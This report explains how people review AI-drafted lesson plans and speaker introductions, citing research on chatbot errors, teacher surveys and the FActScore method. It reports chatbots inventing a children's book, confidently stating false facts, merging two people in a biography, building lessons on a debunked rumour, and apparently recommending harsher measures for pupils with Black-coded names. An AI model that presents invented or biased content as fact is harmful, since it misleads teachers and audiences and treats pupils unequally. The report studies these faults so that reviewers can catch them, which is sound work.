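# Checking AI-drafted lesson plans, formal introductions and other professional documents

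## What does a reviewer of an AI draft have to check?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write a lesson plan, a letter to parents or an introduction for a guest speaker within seconds. A draft, in this report, is a document that a language model has written and no person has yet approved. The reviewer is the person who decides whether to use the draft and who answers for it afterwards, for example to a head teacher or to a speaker whose career it described wrongly. Editors and examiners have long done similar work on human writing, but they could usually ask the author where a date came from, which the reviewer of an AI draft cannot do.

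A reviewer checks a draft one claim at a time. A claim is a single statement that a person can check on its own, such as a date, a definition or a job title. A page of ordinary professional prose may contain dozens of them.

### How a language model produces a draft

A language model computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment in a text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of writing until it predicts well, then train it further to respond usefully to requests. To write a document, the model picks a likely word or fragment, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text until the document is complete.

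The program chooses each word in the same way whether or not its training text contained the relevant fact. After "the two terminals of a battery are positive and", nearly all the probability falls on "negative", because that sentence appears in many textbooks. After "she took her doctorate at the University of", in an introduction of someone about whom little has been published, the probability may be spread over dozens of plausible universities. The program still picks one, and the reader cannot tell from the finished sentence how thinly the probability was spread. Because the training text contained many academic biographies, the program writes such sentences just as fluently when it lacks the information.

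Serio, Yanoski and Tedeschi explain in *AI for Teachers*, a July 2026 guide, that a chatbot generates a likely response, whereas a search engine retrieves a page, and that a chatbot can state false things as confidently as true ones. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, and a user can paste in reliable material, such as a speaker's CV, for the chatbot to work from. Both give the chatbot better information, but a reviewer still has to check the draft because a summary can misstate the page it summarises. Serio and colleagues tell teachers to verify summaries of web results as well.

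### Two drafts and their claims

Suppose that a primary teacher with a degree in languages has to teach ten-year-olds about electric circuits. She asks a chatbot for a fifty-minute lesson plan and gets two tidy pages. Suppose also that a hydrologist who organises a lecture series has invited a speaker he has never met, an expert on groundwater, and asks a chatbot for two paragraphs with which to introduce her. He knows the field well and the person hardly at all. Among the claims in the two drafts are these:

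| Draft | Claim | How this reviewer can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson plan | The word "circuit" comes from the Latin *circuitus*, a going round. | She knows it. |
| Lesson plan | A bulb lights only if cell, wires and bulb form an unbroken loop. | A textbook, or a cell and a bulb on the kitchen table. |
| Lesson plan | If two identical bulbs follow one another in the loop, the second is dimmer, because the first has used up some of the current. | A textbook, or the same kitchen table. |
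| Lesson plan | Each group needs one cell, two bulbs, a switch and three leads to build a single loop. | She can lay out the parts. |
| Lesson plan | The lesson covers the year's objective on drawing circuit diagrams. | The syllabus. |
| Lesson plan | Ten minutes is enough for the groups to build the circuit. | Her judgement of the class. |
| Introduction | "Fossil groundwater" is water that entered the ground thousands of years ago. | He knows it. |
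| Introduction | The speaker is professor of hydrogeology at her university. | Her CV, the university's staff page, or the speaker herself. |
| Introduction | She completed her doctorate in 2009. | Her CV. |
| Introduction | She won a geological society's medal in 2018. | The society's list of winners. |
| Introduction | Her 2016 paper was the first to map the country's fossil groundwater. | Partly his own knowledge, partly a search of the literature. |
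| Introduction | She is among the most influential voices in her field. | His judgement. |

Most entries in the last column name a standard, which is a source outside the model that a person can check a claim against, such as a textbook, a syllabus, an answer key or a person's own CV. The same chatbot's answer when asked if it is sure is not a standard. Standards also vary in quality. A two-year-old CV is good evidence for the year of a doctorate but weak evidence for a current job title, and a claim to have been "first" can't be settled by checking a single page.

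Both reviewers can judge some claims from knowledge but have to look up others. Which claims they have to look up depends on the reviewer as much as on the document. A physics teacher would approve the sentence about the loop immediately but might need to check *circuitus* in a dictionary, and the speaker's closest colleague could correct the biography from memory.

Two of the claims about circuits are wrong. In a single loop the current is the same at every point, so identical bulbs glow equally brightly, though both are dimmer than one bulb would be alone. Four parts in a loop also need four leads to join them. The missing lead is the easier error to find, since a teacher who tries the activity the evening before will find a gap in the circuit. The error about the second bulb is harder to find, because the idea that bulbs use up current is common among children and adults. A teacher who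 last studied physics at fifteen may remember it as true, and would then count the claim among those she knows and not check it in the textbook.

A reviewer can't look up the answer to a question of judgement. Whether ten minutes is enough depends on how quickly these particular children settle down with a box of wires, and no standard covers that. No list of influential hydrogeologists would decide the last sentence of the introduction either, but the organiser can ask himself whether he would be comfortable saying it aloud with the speaker sitting beside him. Guidance for teachers mixes such questions with factual ones. Serio and colleagues want a teacher to review AI material for accuracy and fit with the curriculum, which she can look up, and for tone and suitability for the age group, which she mostly has to judge.

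A reviewer also has to look for missing content, which checking the draft's claims one by one won't reveal. The lesson plan, for example, doesn't warn that if a child joins the two ends of the cell with a lead and no bulb, both lead and cell can get hot. The introduction might give the speaker's whole career but leave out the subject of her talk. The reviewer can find such omissions only by asking what the document should contain.

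### Writing a fact and reviewing one

If the teacher had written the plan herself, she would have had to stop at the part about two bulbs, because she didn't know the answer, and look it up in a textbook. The same page would probably have shown a diagram, and perhaps a caution about short circuits that she had not thought to look for.

The sentence about the second bulb is written in the same even prose as the sentence about Latin, so she has to notice that it is doubtful before she can look for a source. Some chatbots attach links to their statements, which shortens the search if she opens the links and reads what is there. Authors also copy dates wrongly and trust bad websites, but an author who looks things up comes across each fact in a source. A reviewer has to choose which of several dozen facts to look up after they have been written.

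Teachers did not have to do this choosing and searching for plans they researched themselves. *Relief or displacement?* (Dangol, Bowers and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of 22 teachers in a large US school district, draws on earlier studies to list verifying outputs and refining prompts among the new forms of labour that generative AI has brought into teaching. Whether the drafts are worth the extra work seems to vary by task. In NPR's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026), the biology teacher Michele Naber says that multiple-choice questions that once took her upwards of an hour now take five minutes. Joann Purcell, who teaches maths, says in the same piece that finding the mistakes in AI-written questions is such a nuisance that she might as well write her own. These are two anecdotes, and both women were reviewing questions in their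 own subject. The languages teacher has a harder job because she is checking material on circuits, which is outside hers.

### Automation bias and the catch rate

Reviewers often do not check claims they could have checked. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own search and judgement. Psychologists coined the term in the 1990s, in work on pilots and automated cockpit aids, and described two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong output, as when a pilot follows a mistaken recommendation although the other instruments contradict it. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a pilot overlooks a failing engine that the warning system did not flag. Omission here means the person's failure to act, not content missing from a document.

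Both forms also apply to drafts. The teacher who tells her class that the second bulb will be dimmer is an example of the first, because she has acted on wrong output. The second form requires something that works as an alarm, and drafting tools supply several, from a spell-checker's red underlining to the note at the end of a chatbot's reply that asks the user to confirm the dates. An organiser who confirms the dates but not the job title has treated the absence of a warning as a sign that the title is right. Fluent prose may well encourage the same inference, though there are several competing explanations for why reviewers miss errors.

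Researchers measure how well people review by their catch rate, which is the share of the errors in a draft that a reviewer finds and corrects. The circuit plan's table entries contain two factual errors, so a teacher who adds the fourth lead but leaves the dimmer bulb uncorrected has a catch rate of 50% on them. Computing the rate requires knowing how many errors the draft contains, so experimenters often put them in on purpose, as planted errors. The catch rate doesn't measure overcorrection, which is changing or rejecting something that was right. A reviewer who distrusted every sentence would have an excellent catch rate but would ruin the lesson plan. A physics teacher would also be overcorrecting if they fixed both errors and then deleted the Latin derivation because they were convinced the chatbot had made it up.

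### How many teachers draft with AI

Estimates of AI use among teachers depend a good deal on the question asked. Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025) surveyed more than 2,000 US teachers in April 2025 and asked whether, during the 2024–25 school year, they had used "any AI tools, like chatbots, adaptive learning systems, or other interactive AI platforms" for their work or teaching. Sixty per cent had. This includes the use of software that selects exercises for pupils, which gives the teacher no document to review. A separate question, on how often teachers used AI tools when preparing to teach, comes closer to measuring drafting. At least once a month, 37% used AI to prepare to teach and 33% used it to make worksheets.

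Newer US polls found similar figures. In the NPR/Ipsos poll of 545 teachers that NPR published in June 2026, six in ten had used AI to help with work tasks. Education Week's *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (2026) reports a survey of 590 teachers between August and October 2026, in which 62% were using AI tools in their classrooms "a little, some, or a lot", compared with 61% in 2025 and 34% in 2023.

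RAND, a research institute that runs standing panels of American teachers, has recorded a steeper rise. In *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals*, Kaufman, Woo and colleagues cite its autumn 2023 survey, in which nearly one teacher in five was using AI tools for teaching, and warn that the true share is hard to measure. By 2025, according to RAND's *Supporting Responsible AI Use in Schools*, 53% of English, maths and science teachers used AI for school. Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025) dates that figure to the spring and describes the use as help with "instructional planning or teaching". Education Week reports that RAND's figure for maths teaching then rose from 45% in 2025 to 74% in 2026, which seems to conflict with the flat results of Education Week's own survey. The two surveys used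 different questions and sampled different groups, so it would be rash to treat either as the trend. In both, most of the teachers surveyed now use AI in some form.

The largest source outside the United States is the Teaching and Learning International Survey (TALIS), whose 2024 results appear in OECD's *Teaching for today's world*. It asked teachers whether they had used AI in their teaching or to facilitate student learning, and defined AI broadly enough to include speech recognition and the analysis of pupil data. On average across OECD systems, 36% of lower secondary teachers had used AI in these ways in the past year, according to the OECD's summary for France, where the share was 14%. In Singapore and the United Arab Emirates it was around 75%. Of the teachers who used AI, 64% used it to generate lesson plans or activities. Multiplying the two averages gives roughly 23% of all lower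 secondary teachers, though the survey is now two years old. Primary teachers, such as the languages graduate, reported less use than secondary teachers, according to the New Zealand magazine School News.

Wespieser, in *From novelty to normal*, reports British polling by Teacher Tapp in which a majority of teachers used AI weekly for school work by autumn 2025. Lesson planning was the most common use, at 54%, but 41% used it for letters to parents and 39% for school reports. RAND also lists recommendation letters among the documents American teachers write with AI. Like the speaker's introduction, such letters and reports contain claims about a particular person, which a reviewer can't check against a textbook.

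In a Gallup survey of 2,069 US public-school teachers in February and March 2026, 18% had received formal guidance from school administrators on how to use AI tools (Ash and Senseman, *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*). Another 48% had only informal guidance, such as conversations or shared habits, and 34% had none. For each task, including lesson preparation, fewer than one teacher in ten had formal guidance.

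## What goes wrong in AI-drafted lesson plans?

The languages teacher's circuit plan contained a false statement about current, one lead too few and no warning about short circuits. Researchers who have examined real AI-drafted lesson plans report the same kinds of fault, as well as wrong answers to quiz questions, books that do not exist, material that does not fit the syllabus or the pupils, undemanding activities, and bias that a reader can detect only by comparing many documents. They have studied the teaching in these plans much more closely than the accuracy of their facts.

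### False facts and invented books

In *Opportunities and risks involved in using ChatGPT*, Powell and Courchesne (2024) asked ChatGPT 3.5 for a first-grade science lesson on how offspring resemble their parents. After follow-up requests, they had a plan that matched the Massachusetts curriculum within half an hour. When they asked for a published book to read to the class, ChatGPT suggested *Why Do Tigers Have Stripes?*, which it attributed to Mary Kay Carson. Carson exists and has written similar books, but the researchers searched Amazon and university library databases, asked a school librarian, and concluded that ChatGPT had made the book up. A program that assembles likely words can easily join a real author to a plausible title, and a reviewer who recognises the author has less reason to doubt the book.

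Later work found the same fault. *Automatic Large Language Models Creation of Interactive Learning Lessons* (2025) lists unreliable academic references among the weaknesses of model-written lessons. *How Does Generative AI Support Inquiry-Based Learning?*, a systematic review of AI in inquiry-based teaching, records a fabricated source in a lesson plan and vague or incorrect laboratory methods elsewhere. Of the 66 studies reviewed, 21 reported inaccurate or invented content, but that count doesn't measure how often lesson plans contain it.

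A teacher's request can also introduce a false claim into a lesson plan. In 2025, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for families and schools, tested several AI teacher assistants. These are chatbots packaged for classroom work, such as MagicSchool and Khanmigo. The testers asked about the rumour that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating pets, which reporters and officials had widely debunked. CSBA's *Research highlights areas of concern with AI teacher assistants* reports that neither Khanmigo nor MagicSchool pointed out that the rumour was false, and that both suggested lessons linking it to food insecurity and economic conditions. A teacher who believed the rumour would have received a lesson based on it, with nothing in the draft to prompt her to check it.

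### What the curators of Shiksha Copilot corrected

*Shiksha Copilot* (Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI lesson-planning tool of the same name, which 1,043 teachers in government schools in the Indian state of Karnataka used between December 2024 and March 2025. The project kept a detailed record of people correcting the AI-drafted plans. Curators reviewed each plan before any teacher saw it. The 23 curators were experienced teachers and student educators, each with at least a bachelor's degree in the subject they reviewed.

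OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted the learning objectives for a topic, and a curator corrected them. The model then wrote an English lesson plan from the corrected objectives and from passages that the software had retrieved from the state's textbooks. A curator rated and edited the plan block by block, where a block is one part of the lesson, such as an activity or a set of questions. A separate model translated the finished plan into Kannada, the state's official language, and a Kannada-speaking curator corrected the translation.

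Curators found the learning objectives weak. For a lesson on the reflection of light, the model's proposed objectives covered basic definitions but left out the types of mirror and how mirrors form images. A plan written from these objectives could be accurate and still fail to teach the topic. After the curators extensively rewrote the objectives, they found that the resulting plans needed little work.

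Curators judged 96% of the 7,744 English blocks suitable for the classroom without changes. They edited the other 314, and about seven in ten of those edits concerned formatting, such as line breaks and bold type. The rest changed the substance of roughly 92 blocks, or about one for every ten plans, and often involved multiple-choice questions. Mathematics curators found questions that had incorrect options or listed the same answer twice. They checked these questions with particular care because pupils would use them directly.

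These numbers count only what curators noticed and chose to change, so they don't measure the error rate in the drafts. One curator edited no blocks, while another edited 17%. The share of edited blocks also varied by subject, from under 1% in social science to 6% in English, but differences between curators accounted for almost four times as much of the variation as differences between subjects. Only one curator reviewed each plan, so nobody can tell whether the curator who changed nothing had better drafts or read them less strictly, or what share of the errors curators caught.

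The Kannada plans looked much worse. In a sample of 26, curators edited 94% of the blocks, almost always to fix the language. The translation model used a word for eyeglasses instead of mirrors, and "uniformity" instead of "symmetry". It translated some sentences so literally that they made little sense, and left English words in others. Curators edited the mathematics plans most, changing 99% of blocks, probably because mathematical terms are rare in everyday Kannada. Since the curators had already approved the English originals, the difference between the two languages reflects the quality of the translation more than the quality of the lessons.

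Teachers then rated 87% of the corrected English plans and 81% of the corrected Kannada ones "very good". The tool's logs recorded edits to fewer than 2% of the roughly 5,500 plans teachers created from the curated versions, but interviews showed that many teachers adapted the plans in their heads and rarely recorded the changes, mostly because they lacked time. The logs therefore can't show how many of the remaining faults teachers noticed.

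### Fit with the syllabus and the class

In interviews, the Karnataka teachers complained mostly that the plans did not fit their classes. A sixth-grade mathematics teacher found that material labelled for beginners assumed number skills her pupils were still learning. Other teachers wanted pictures. The plans contained only text, and even one on parallelograms had no drawing of one, so teachers had to look for images online. The designers had left out digital material partly on purpose, because many of the schools had no projector.

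A plan can miss the syllabus even when it covers the right topic. *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (Liu, 2025) cites Baytak's analysis of 18 seventh-grade plans from ChatGPT and Gemini, which found that the plans' objectives were narrower than those in New Jersey's curriculum. A reviewer who compared only the headings would have passed them. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* warns that if a teacher generates each lesson separately, the lessons may lose the order in which a good curriculum builds one idea on another. It recommends giving the tool the school's existing materials to work from.

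Liu also measured the reading level of plans that he had five chatbots write on the electromagnetic spectrum for American pupils in grades 9 to 12. The formula he applied uses the length of sentences and words to estimate how many years of schooling a text requires. DeepSeek's plans averaged grade 9 and Claude's averaged grade 20, which corresponds to postgraduate study. A high score would be a fault in a worksheet, but it matters less in a lesson plan, which teachers read and pupils mostly do not. Such a formula may also inflate the score by counting a bulleted list without full stops as one long sentence.

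### What 310 civics plans asked pupils to do

*Civic Education in the Age of AI* (Trust, Maloy and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of teaching quality in AI-drafted lesson plans. It covers 310 plans, with 2,230 activities, collected in August 2024 from ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Microsoft's Copilot. The plans were for the 53 objectives in Massachusetts's eighth-grade civics curriculum. Gemini returned no plans for seven objectives, including ones on elections and political protest, because Google had restricted its answers on elections that year.

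To choose realistic prompts, the researchers asked ten local history teachers what they would type. Most gave a single broad request, and only two said they would follow up with another. The researchers therefore used two short prompts for each objective, one asking for "a lesson plan" on the topic and the other for "a highly interactive lesson plan".

They labelled each activity by the most demanding thing pupils had to do, using a scale called Bloom's taxonomy. Its levels are remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create, and educators call the last three higher-order thinking. The researchers judged the task itself rather than the plan's wording. Many activities used the word "analyze" but only required pupils to explain something, so the researchers gave them the lower label. Two researchers labelled all the plans, the other two checked the labels, and all four resolved disagreements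 through discussion.

| Level | Share of 2,230 activities |
|---|---|
| Remember | 45% |
| Apply | 24% |
| Understand | 21% |
| Analyse, evaluate or create | 10% |

A plan had about seven activities, and on average fewer than one involved higher-order thinking. Those that did were often optional. In Gemini's plans, 85% of the extension tasks involved higher-order thinking, compared with 9% of the activities for the lesson itself. Asking for a "highly interactive" lesson did little to help. The share of Gemini's activities that involved remembering fell from 61% to 43%, but the share in which pupils created something also fell slightly, from 9% to 8%.

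The researchers then looked for multicultural content, using four levels devised by the education scholar James Banks. A lesson at the first, or lowest, level mentions a notable person or a holiday. A second-level lesson adds material about a group without changing the main story, a third-level lesson tells events from several groups' points of view, and a fourth-level lesson has pupils act on a social problem. Trust and colleagues found no multicultural content in 94% of activities. Nearly all the rest were at the second level, one reached the third and none reached the fourth.

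How worrying these percentages are depends on what they are compared with. The study did not compare the AI plans with human-written ones, but it cites earlier work that found similar weaknesses in lessons on Teachers Pay Teachers, a popular online marketplace. Any lesson includes some remembering, if only because the teacher has to introduce the topic, and not every civics activity needs multicultural content. A short discussion of how the three branches of government check one another would have scored zero on that measure. The prompts also asked for neither quality and did not give the pupils' age.

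Some individual plans leave out content that the lesson clearly needs. A ChatGPT plan on civil rights and equal protection for "Race, Gender, and Disability" did not mention any campaigner for women's or disabled people's rights, any landmark Supreme Court case or the Americans With Disabilities Act of 1990, although the lesson's title called for this content. Powell and Courchesne found a smaller gap in their first-grade lesson, which had the teacher discuss heredity, variation and traits but set aside no time to explain the words. It also had the children make observations but included no instructions for the teacher on how to guide them. An experienced teacher would supply these things without thinking, but the researchers worried that a new teacher would not notice they were missing.

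### Bias across many drafts

A reviewer who reads one draft at a time can't see some faults. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) describes how Common Sense Media tested for one such fault, racial bias, in behaviour intervention plans, which set out how school staff will respond to a pupil's conduct. The tools that write these plans also write lesson plans. The researchers wrote one prompt about a pupil who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They ran it in MagicSchool and Google's Gemini, 50 times with names common among white Americans and 50 times with names common among Black Americans. Half were girls' names and half were boys'.

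Gemini's plan for "Annie" recommended calm, consistent responses and consistent positive reinforcement. For "Lakeesha", it recommended immediate responses to aggression, and reinforcement when she behaved as desired. The plan for "Kareem" was for staff to define expectations and teach replacement behaviours, with no mention of reinforcement. Each plan might pass as reasonable advice, but the researchers concluded that, across the whole set, the tools recommended more punitive measures for the pupils with Black-coded names.

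Chatbots give varying answers to the same prompt, so three examples prove little and the finding depends on the hundred runs. Chalkbeat does not say how large the difference was. Google and MagicSchool both said they could not reproduce it, though Google turned off the Google Classroom shortcut for writing such plans while it did more testing. The finding is disputed, but the method is sound and a school could repeat it in an afternoon. A teacher who asks for one plan for one child cannot check for the difference, because there is no other plan to compare it with.

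The testers also found stereotypes and sanitised accounts of history in lesson materials. Some were obvious, but Education Week (2025) reports that Robbie Torney, the organisation's head of AI programmes, was more concerned about the subtler cases because teachers would miss them more easily.

### Few counts of factual errors

Hardly anyone has counted the false claims in AI-drafted lesson plans by subject. The edit rates from Karnataka come closest, but they depend too much on the curator to be used to rank the subjects. Trust and colleagues reported on thinking skills and multicultural content but did not count factual errors.

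Liu tried to count false facts with software that searched 15 physics plans for equations and constants, such as the speed of light, and compared them with reference values. It found none, but its "hallucination index" still gave every chatbot a score between 2 and 3 because it counted each expected item missing from a plan as a minor error. A reader who saw only the scores would think the plans contained falsehoods. The test also covered only one topic, and its automated check for expected items could miss a wrong explanation in ordinary words, like the one about the second bulb. The dates are doubtful too. Liu says the chatbots wrote the plans in June 2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5, one of the models he names, until August.

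Better counts of errors exist for other kinds of teaching material. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined a model's feedback on students' answers in statistics exams and found at least one error in 7% of the feedback responses. About 3% of the feedback on correct answers contained an error, compared with about 11% of the feedback on wrong answers. One common mistake was assuming the wrong scale for a variable in a regression. The feedback on 13 of the 38 exam tasks had no errors, so a lecturer who checked only a few of those tasks could have concluded that the model's feedback was flawless.

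Results were better on a different task in *What Don't You Understand?* (2026), where university lecturers in immunology and physiology judged a model's lists of misconceptions that students might hold about difficult topics. They rated 94% of the items excellent and found one small imprecision and no invented facts. Explaining a likely misunderstanding in a well-documented science may be easier for a model than marking an individual student's calculation. Lesson plans contain both explanations and worked answers, so neither result gives an error rate for them.

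Much recent evaluation does not look for errors. *StudentBench* (2026) had experts compare pairs of AI-written lesson plans for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and ranked the models by which plans the experts preferred. The experts considered factors such as how relevant the concepts were and how the plan allocated time. Such rankings show which model plans better, but one plan will still win when both contain the same false claim. Students in the study could flag model answers they disagreed with, but the paper cautions that these flags are not verified errors.

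### Older models and current ones

The invented tiger book came from ChatGPT 3.5, which could not open outside websites, according to its replies to the researchers. A current chatbot with web search can look for a book before recommending it, which should make invented titles rarer. The civics plans and Shiksha Copilot both relied on GPT-4o or models of its generation, which developers have since replaced several times. The findings about wrong quiz answers and poor Kannada may well be out of date, but no one has published a repeat with newer models to confirm this.

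Weak teaching design has lasted longer. Liu, who names models from the second half of 2025, found that most learning objectives still asked pupils to remember or understand. The chatbots' objectives averaged between 1.6 and 2.3 on a scale from 1 (remembering) to 6 (creating). His software rated each objective by its main verb, which had been misleading in the civics plans, so the true level could be even lower. Several studies in *How Does Generative AI Support Inquiry-Based Learning?* similarly found that plans meant to have pupils investigate a question ended up telling them the answer. A better-informed model might still write accurate but undemanding plans, though a teacher can ask for harder tasks.

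Common Sense Media (2026) assessed Gemini for schools in January 2026 and warned that it could produce lesson plans with subtle biases, so teachers would need to review the plans carefully.

### Which faults a specialist would see

One of the Karnataka curators, who taught English and social science, said that setting the learning objectives definitely required an expert teacher, but that a regular teacher could spot the two or three small things wrong in a finished plan. However, she could report only the faults she had noticed, and an expert had already fixed the objectives in the plans she reviewed. Teaching experience also matters, separately from subject knowledge. Common Sense Media warns that new teachers may be comfortable with the technology but lack the judgement to evaluate its output.

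None of these studies recorded what a reviewer from another subject would have missed, so the entries below are inferences from the cases.

| Fault | A specialist in the subject | An experienced teacher of another subject |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | Usually sees it on reading. | Has to look it up, and may believe it. |
| Wrong answer in a quiz | Sees it on working through the question. | Sees a repeated option, but may accept a wrong answer. |
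| Invented book or article | May find the title unfamiliar, but has to search for it. | Has to search for it, and can do so equally well. |
| Objectives narrower than the syllabus | Usually sees it from memory. | Can see it by comparing the two line by line. |
| Material too hard for the class | Sees it if they know the pupils. | Sees it if they know the pupils, unless the difficulty lies in the subject itself. |
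| Undemanding activities | Sees them if they look past the verbs. | Sees most of them. |
| Missing content | Notices an absent concept, case or safety warning. | Notices an absent picture or discussion question, but seldom an absent concept. |
| Wrong technical term in a translation | Sees it if they teach in that language. | Sees a clumsy sentence, but may accept the wrong term. |
| Bias across many drafts | Cannot see it in one draft. | Cannot see it in one draft. |

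## What goes wrong in AI-drafted formal introductions?

A chatbot has far less material for the introduction of the hydrologist's guest speaker than for the lesson plan, because thousands of textbooks explain electric circuits but perhaps only a handful of web pages describe the speaker. Letters of recommendation have the same weakness. The introduction to a research paper is about a subject rather than a person, but it makes similar claims about who did what and who did it first.

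### Typical errors about people

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three AI systems for short biographies and compared the results with Wikipedia. They then examined 30 claims that human checkers had marked as unsupported, all from PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers. These claims include most of the errors an organiser is likely to meet.

One biography merged two people. It said that William Waldegrave, a British politician born in 1946, was a grandson of King James II, who died in 1701. Wikipedia names James II as the grandfather of James Waldegrave, an eighteenth-century diplomat and the first holder of the family title. A speaker who shares a full name with another academic is more likely to be confused in this way, because a search for her name will return pages about both.

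Other claims were close to the truth. The baseball player Eric Hacker had been the International League's Pitcher of the Week, but his biography listed him as Pitcher of the Year. The fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in 2020, three years before the date in his biography. PerplexityAI also credited the actress Julia Faye with a part in *Cleopatra* (1934), although neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentions it. In a biography of the actor Chadwick Boseman, it copied a journalist's tribute almost word for word and presented it as fact. An organiser who read out such a sentence would be vouching for praise without knowing its source.

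Ten of the 30 claims contained a wrong name, number or date that a single sentence in Wikipedia could correct. Seven took longer to check because the checker had to read a whole page to confirm that something wasn't there. In three cases the checker was wrong, typically because the fact was on a different Wikipedia page, so deleting those claims would have been an overcorrection.

An AI-drafted introduction may give a speaker's old job because the model's training text ends on a certain date and can't include a job the speaker took later. Web search helps only partly, because universities and conferences leave old staff pages and programmes online for years. The model may also invent a degree or prize, as ChatGPT did with the tiger book.

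### How FActScore works

Min and colleagues needed a way to score a biography that is partly right. Their method, also called FActScore, has four steps:

1. The researchers choose a person and ask the model for a biography.
2. One worker splits the biography into claims, each containing a single piece of information.
3. A second worker compares every claim with a chosen standard, in this case the English Wikipedia, and labels it supported, not supported or irrelevant.
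4. The researchers divide the number of supported claims by the number of all claims. A model's overall score is the average over all the people for whom it produced a biography.

Whole sentences would be too coarse a unit for checking. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. *OpenFActScore* (2025), which describes an open-source version of the method, explains that with smaller units, the checker doesn't have to decide when a sentence counts as partly supported.

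Suppose the organiser's draft says: "Our speaker is a hydrogeologist and a professor at her university, where she directs the water institute. She took her first degree in geology and completed her doctorate in 2009. In 2018 she won a geological society's medal. Her 2016 paper on the country's fossil groundwater was the first to map it." He splits it into ten claims and checks them against an up-to-date CV the speaker has sent him.

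| Claim | Her CV | Label |
|---|---|---|
| She is a hydrogeologist. | Agrees. | Supported |
| She is a professor at her university. | Agrees. | Supported |
| She directs its water institute. | She stepped down last year. | Not supported |
| Her first degree was in geology. | Agrees. | Supported |
| She has a doctorate. | Agrees. | Supported |
| She completed it in 2009. | 2011. | Not supported |
| She won a geological society's medal. | Agrees. | Supported |
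| She won it in 2018. | Agrees. | Supported |
| She published a paper on the country's fossil groundwater in 2016. | Agrees. | Supported |
| The paper was the first to map it. | Lists the paper, with nothing about earlier maps. | Not supported |

Seven of the ten claims have support, so the score is 70%. The last claim may still be true, because FActScore measures agreement with one standard. Another standard, such as a review of the groundwater literature, might support it.

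The FActScore paper states three assumptions behind its method. The first is that people wouldn't dispute whether the standard supports a claim, so the method doesn't help with a sentence like "she is among the most influential voices in her field". The second is that the standard doesn't contradict itself, but a CV and an old staff page often disagree. The third is that every claim has equal weight. The speaker would probably mind a wrong job title more than a wrong year for her doctorate, but either error lowers the score by ten points.

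FActScore also does not penalise missing content. The organiser could raise his draft to 100% by deleting the three doubtful claims, or by deleting everything except "she is a hydrogeologist". Min and colleagues cite a short biography of Mary I of England that was almost entirely accurate but did not explain how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. An introduction would likewise lose no points for leaving out the subject of the talk.

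### The 2023 results

The researchers chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from many countries and professions. They paid freelancers $15 to $25 an hour to split and label the biographies, which cost about $4 per biography. Two freelancers independently labelled a tenth of the material and agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the system.

The shares in this table exclude people a system declined to write about. ChatGPT declined for 14% of people, which probably improved its score.

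| System | Claims per biography | Supported (FActScore) | Not supported | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model | 26 | 42.5% | 43.4% | 14.1% |
| ChatGPT | 35 | 58.3% | 32.1% | 9.7% |
| PerplexityAI, with web search | 41 | 71.5% | 12.2% | 16.3% |

ChatGPT's biographies contained an average of about eleven claims that Wikipedia did not support. PerplexityAI did better than its overall score suggests, because more than half of its lost points came from irrelevant material, much of it copied from search results. An organiser can usually recognise and delete such material without looking anything up.

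ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the people mentioned most often in the training text to 16% for those mentioned least. PerplexityAI's score also fell, by half, even though it searches the web. Even the least-mentioned people in the sample had a Wikipedia page, and many conference speakers don't have one.

Accuracy also fell towards the end of a biography. The researchers suggest this is because biographies begin with nationality and profession, which many sources repeat, and because early errors lead to later ones. Prizes and recent projects often come last in a speaker introduction, so they may be more prone to error. PerplexityAI's citations did not indicate which sentences were supported. It attached them to 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones.

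Min and colleagues also scored other models with an automatic version of the method, in which a model labelled the claims. GPT-4, then new, was about as precise as ChatGPT but made 61 claims per biography, compared with ChatGPT's 37. If two drafts are equally precise, the longer one contains more errors for a reviewer to find.

### Newer models and web search

These scores are out of date because developers have replaced all three systems. A current chatbot is unlikely to get four in ten claims wrong about a well-known person, but few error rates have been published for newer models writing about people.

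*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, to write biographies of 524 computer scientists, who resemble a conference speaker more closely than film stars do. The check ran in the opposite direction from FActScore, starting with facts that other researchers had collected about each scientist by 2023 and comparing each fact with the biography. This would catch a wrong university, but it would miss an invented prize if none of the collected facts concerned prizes. It also couldn't reveal that a post listed in the biography had become outdated since 2023. The paper is about a statistical method for estimating proportions, and the biographies are one of its test cases.

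Wikipedia can't be used to check claims about someone who isn't in it. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) instead compares an AI-written autobiography, scene by scene, with independent records of the life it describes. Its authors know of no earlier benchmark that used the verified record of a human life in this way. They call the false scenes confabulation, meaning fluent, confident invention that fills a gap. A speaker's CV is a small record of the same kind, but it covers posts and prizes and seldom the anecdotes that make an introduction pleasant to hear.

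Without newer figures for famous and obscure people, it is hard to tell how much of the gap between 80% and 16% remains. Better models and better search have probably raised both numbers, but neither can supply a fact that nobody has put online, so the gap may well persist.

### When others act on a false statement

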